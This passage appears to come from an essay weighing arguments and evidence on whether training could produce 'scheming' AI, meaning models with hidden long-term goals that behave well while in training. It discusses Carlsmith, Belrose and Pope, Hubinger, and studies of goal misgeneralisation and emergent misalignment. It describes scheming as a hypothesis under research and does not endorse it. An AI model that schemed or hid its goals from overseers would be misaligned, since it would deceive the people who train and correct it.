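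If the network has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one weight per bit, using a concept as a goal would take 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Some labels might be shorter than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts with the developers' goal at position 12,634 and a goal that would motivate scheming somewhere in the first 100. The smaller number takes about 7 fewer bits to write.

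Whether 7 or 50 bits is a small saving depends on why simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights out of a trillion should make hardly any difference. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, saving 7 bits makes a goal more than 100 times as likely, and saving 50 bits makes it about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume this halving rule, so he can consistently call the saving tiny, but that wouldn't persuade somebody who accepts the rule. If every label is equally long, no goal is simpler than another, leaving only the number of goals that would lead to scheming to consider.

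There is some experimental evidence that a network needs little extra information to use what it already knows. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that makes a language model perform a task to a given standard. The program can use the model's existing weights, which don't count toward its length, but it must include any prompt, training examples or new weights in compressed form.

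Without such a program, the tested models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. The best results could require much larger programs, and one model's mathematics score kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

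These figures are upper limits on the information needed to get a model to perform a task. A prompt that gets a model to do arithmetic doesn't necessarily give it a lasting goal that it would pursue in other situations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore support the general idea that a model with existing knowledge needs little extra information to produce a new behaviour, but they do not test Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits or compare how much information two goals require.

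Carlsmith sees another problem with the simplicity argument. If training selected the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path training took, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if hydrogen was the simplest concept in its world model. He thinks it more likely that a network would acquire a goal related to its training, but that would also make the developers' goal easier to acquire. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be quite small. He still calls scheming "a worryingly plausible outcome" in the summary of his full report, which also considers arguments that don't rely on simplicity.

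### What to count

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that, because more schemers are possible, training will probably produce one. They point out that the same reasoning implies that networks will always overfit. They cite an experiment that trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to the remaining problems, but the network learned to add.

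They argue that counting arguments treat every possibility as equally likely without justification, and that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't," for example, would give any event a probability of 50%. They also doubt that networks have a separate part that holds a goal. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, so one can't count possible goals as if training drew one at random and inserted it. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

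In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith compares the question to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to give Chinese food a substantial probability. The city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob went golfing last week is little evidence about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't usually overfit is evidence against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. A bias towards simplicity is an obvious candidate, and it might favour schemers. Carlsmith adds that people do seem to act on goals they represent, for example when they buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

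Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted programs. Under Solomonoff's prior, a 100-bit program for a general rule has a probability of 2^−100. Suppose a program that memorises the examples takes 200 bits, plus 50 more to set its answers to new cases. There are 2^50 such programs, each with a probability of 2^−250, so their total probability is 2^−200. The general rule is therefore 2^100 times as probable, and counting programs in this way doesn't predict overfitting.

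A preference for simple goals can favour scheming even if each schemer's goal takes more bits to specify than the developers' goal. Suppose that each extra bit halves a goal's probability, and that the developers' goal takes 30 bits. A schemer's goal takes 45, with 20 to specify that it is long-term and 25 to specify which long-term goal it is. If all 2^25 possible values of those last 25 bits give workable goals, their total probability is 2^−20, which is 1,024 times that of the developers' goal. Hubinger accepts that one could dispute whether "long-term" takes fewer bits to specify than the developers' goal. In a description language that added 30 bits to "long-term", the odds would be about a million to one in favour of the developers' goal.

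Belrose answered that this method is not neutral, because it gives short programs exponentially more weight, and that there is no reason to expect reasoning about abstract computers to apply to neural networks. Belrose later denied that Kolmogorov complexity is the right framework for networks, and said elsewhere that any link between Kolmogorov complexity and networks' simplicity bias would be a shock. That goes too far, because the studies by Mingard, Goldblum and their colleagues found that networks favour outputs with short descriptions, which also have low Kolmogorov complexity. But those studies don't show that networks rank goals by program length, let alone that a difference of 20 bits would matter. Hubinger agrees that applying such theory to real networks is "quite fraught".

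Belrose and Pope also argue that known biases work against scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply once it had an opportunity. Carlsmith notes that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the opportunity arises. The change is therefore abrupt in its actions but not in its goal, and the bias towards smooth functions concerns outputs.

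One can also count the weight settings that produce a given behavior, which is closer to what training works with. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random weights are to behave almost exactly like a given trained network. The less likely this is, the longer the network's description. The paper compares an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which had learned to classify its training pictures correctly but do badly on others. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume of possible weights, so its description was longer.

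This supports the idea that networks which generalise badly are more complex, at least for a failure that researchers produced deliberately. It does not show whether a schemer would be more complex. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Detecting a 50-bit difference between two goals would require an estimate accurate to about 4 parts in 100 million. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

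### Which goals networks have learned

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent: for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the objects' scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach first more often.

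Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, although "red" and "cross" are about equally easy to say. In an example from Hubinger's talk, however, networks that could classify objects by either colour or shape always used colour. In the digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, which feature the networks used depended on the amount of data and how reliable each feature was. The length of their English descriptions is therefore a poor guide to which of two features a network will use.

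The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After learning to find one object, 96 of the agents went through a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. They continued to value features of the earlier goal, even features that the new one lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably, but across all the agents, a model that ignored the order predicted their choices almost as well as one that included it. These results suggest that how easily a network learns a goal depends partly on what it has already learned. Brown and Young used one type of network and did not repeat any agent's training.

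Agents can also pursue goals that nobody rewarded. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse had to use keys to open chests. In some test levels it could reach at most three chests, but it tended to collect more keys than it could use. Neither the mouse nor the maze agents were schemers, because their developers could see the unintended goal in their behaviour and nothing suggests that the agents knew they were in training.

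The evidence from language models mostly concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this happens in many models, even when training adjusts only a very small set of added weights. That would make sense if the model already represented bad behaviour in general and needed only a small change to produce it, but the paper describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to restore good behaviour almost at once, but this was largely because of differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

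Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. They also varied the training schedule, but did not find a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model's existing representations influence what it learns next. But none of these studies measured the length of a goal in bits, and bad answers to test questions are not evidence of a long-term plan.

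A direct test would be to measure how simple each of several goals is for a network, then give the network those goals in training that fits them all equally well. Marty and colleagues did this for colour and shape, but nobody has yet made a similar measurement for a long-term goal in a large language model.
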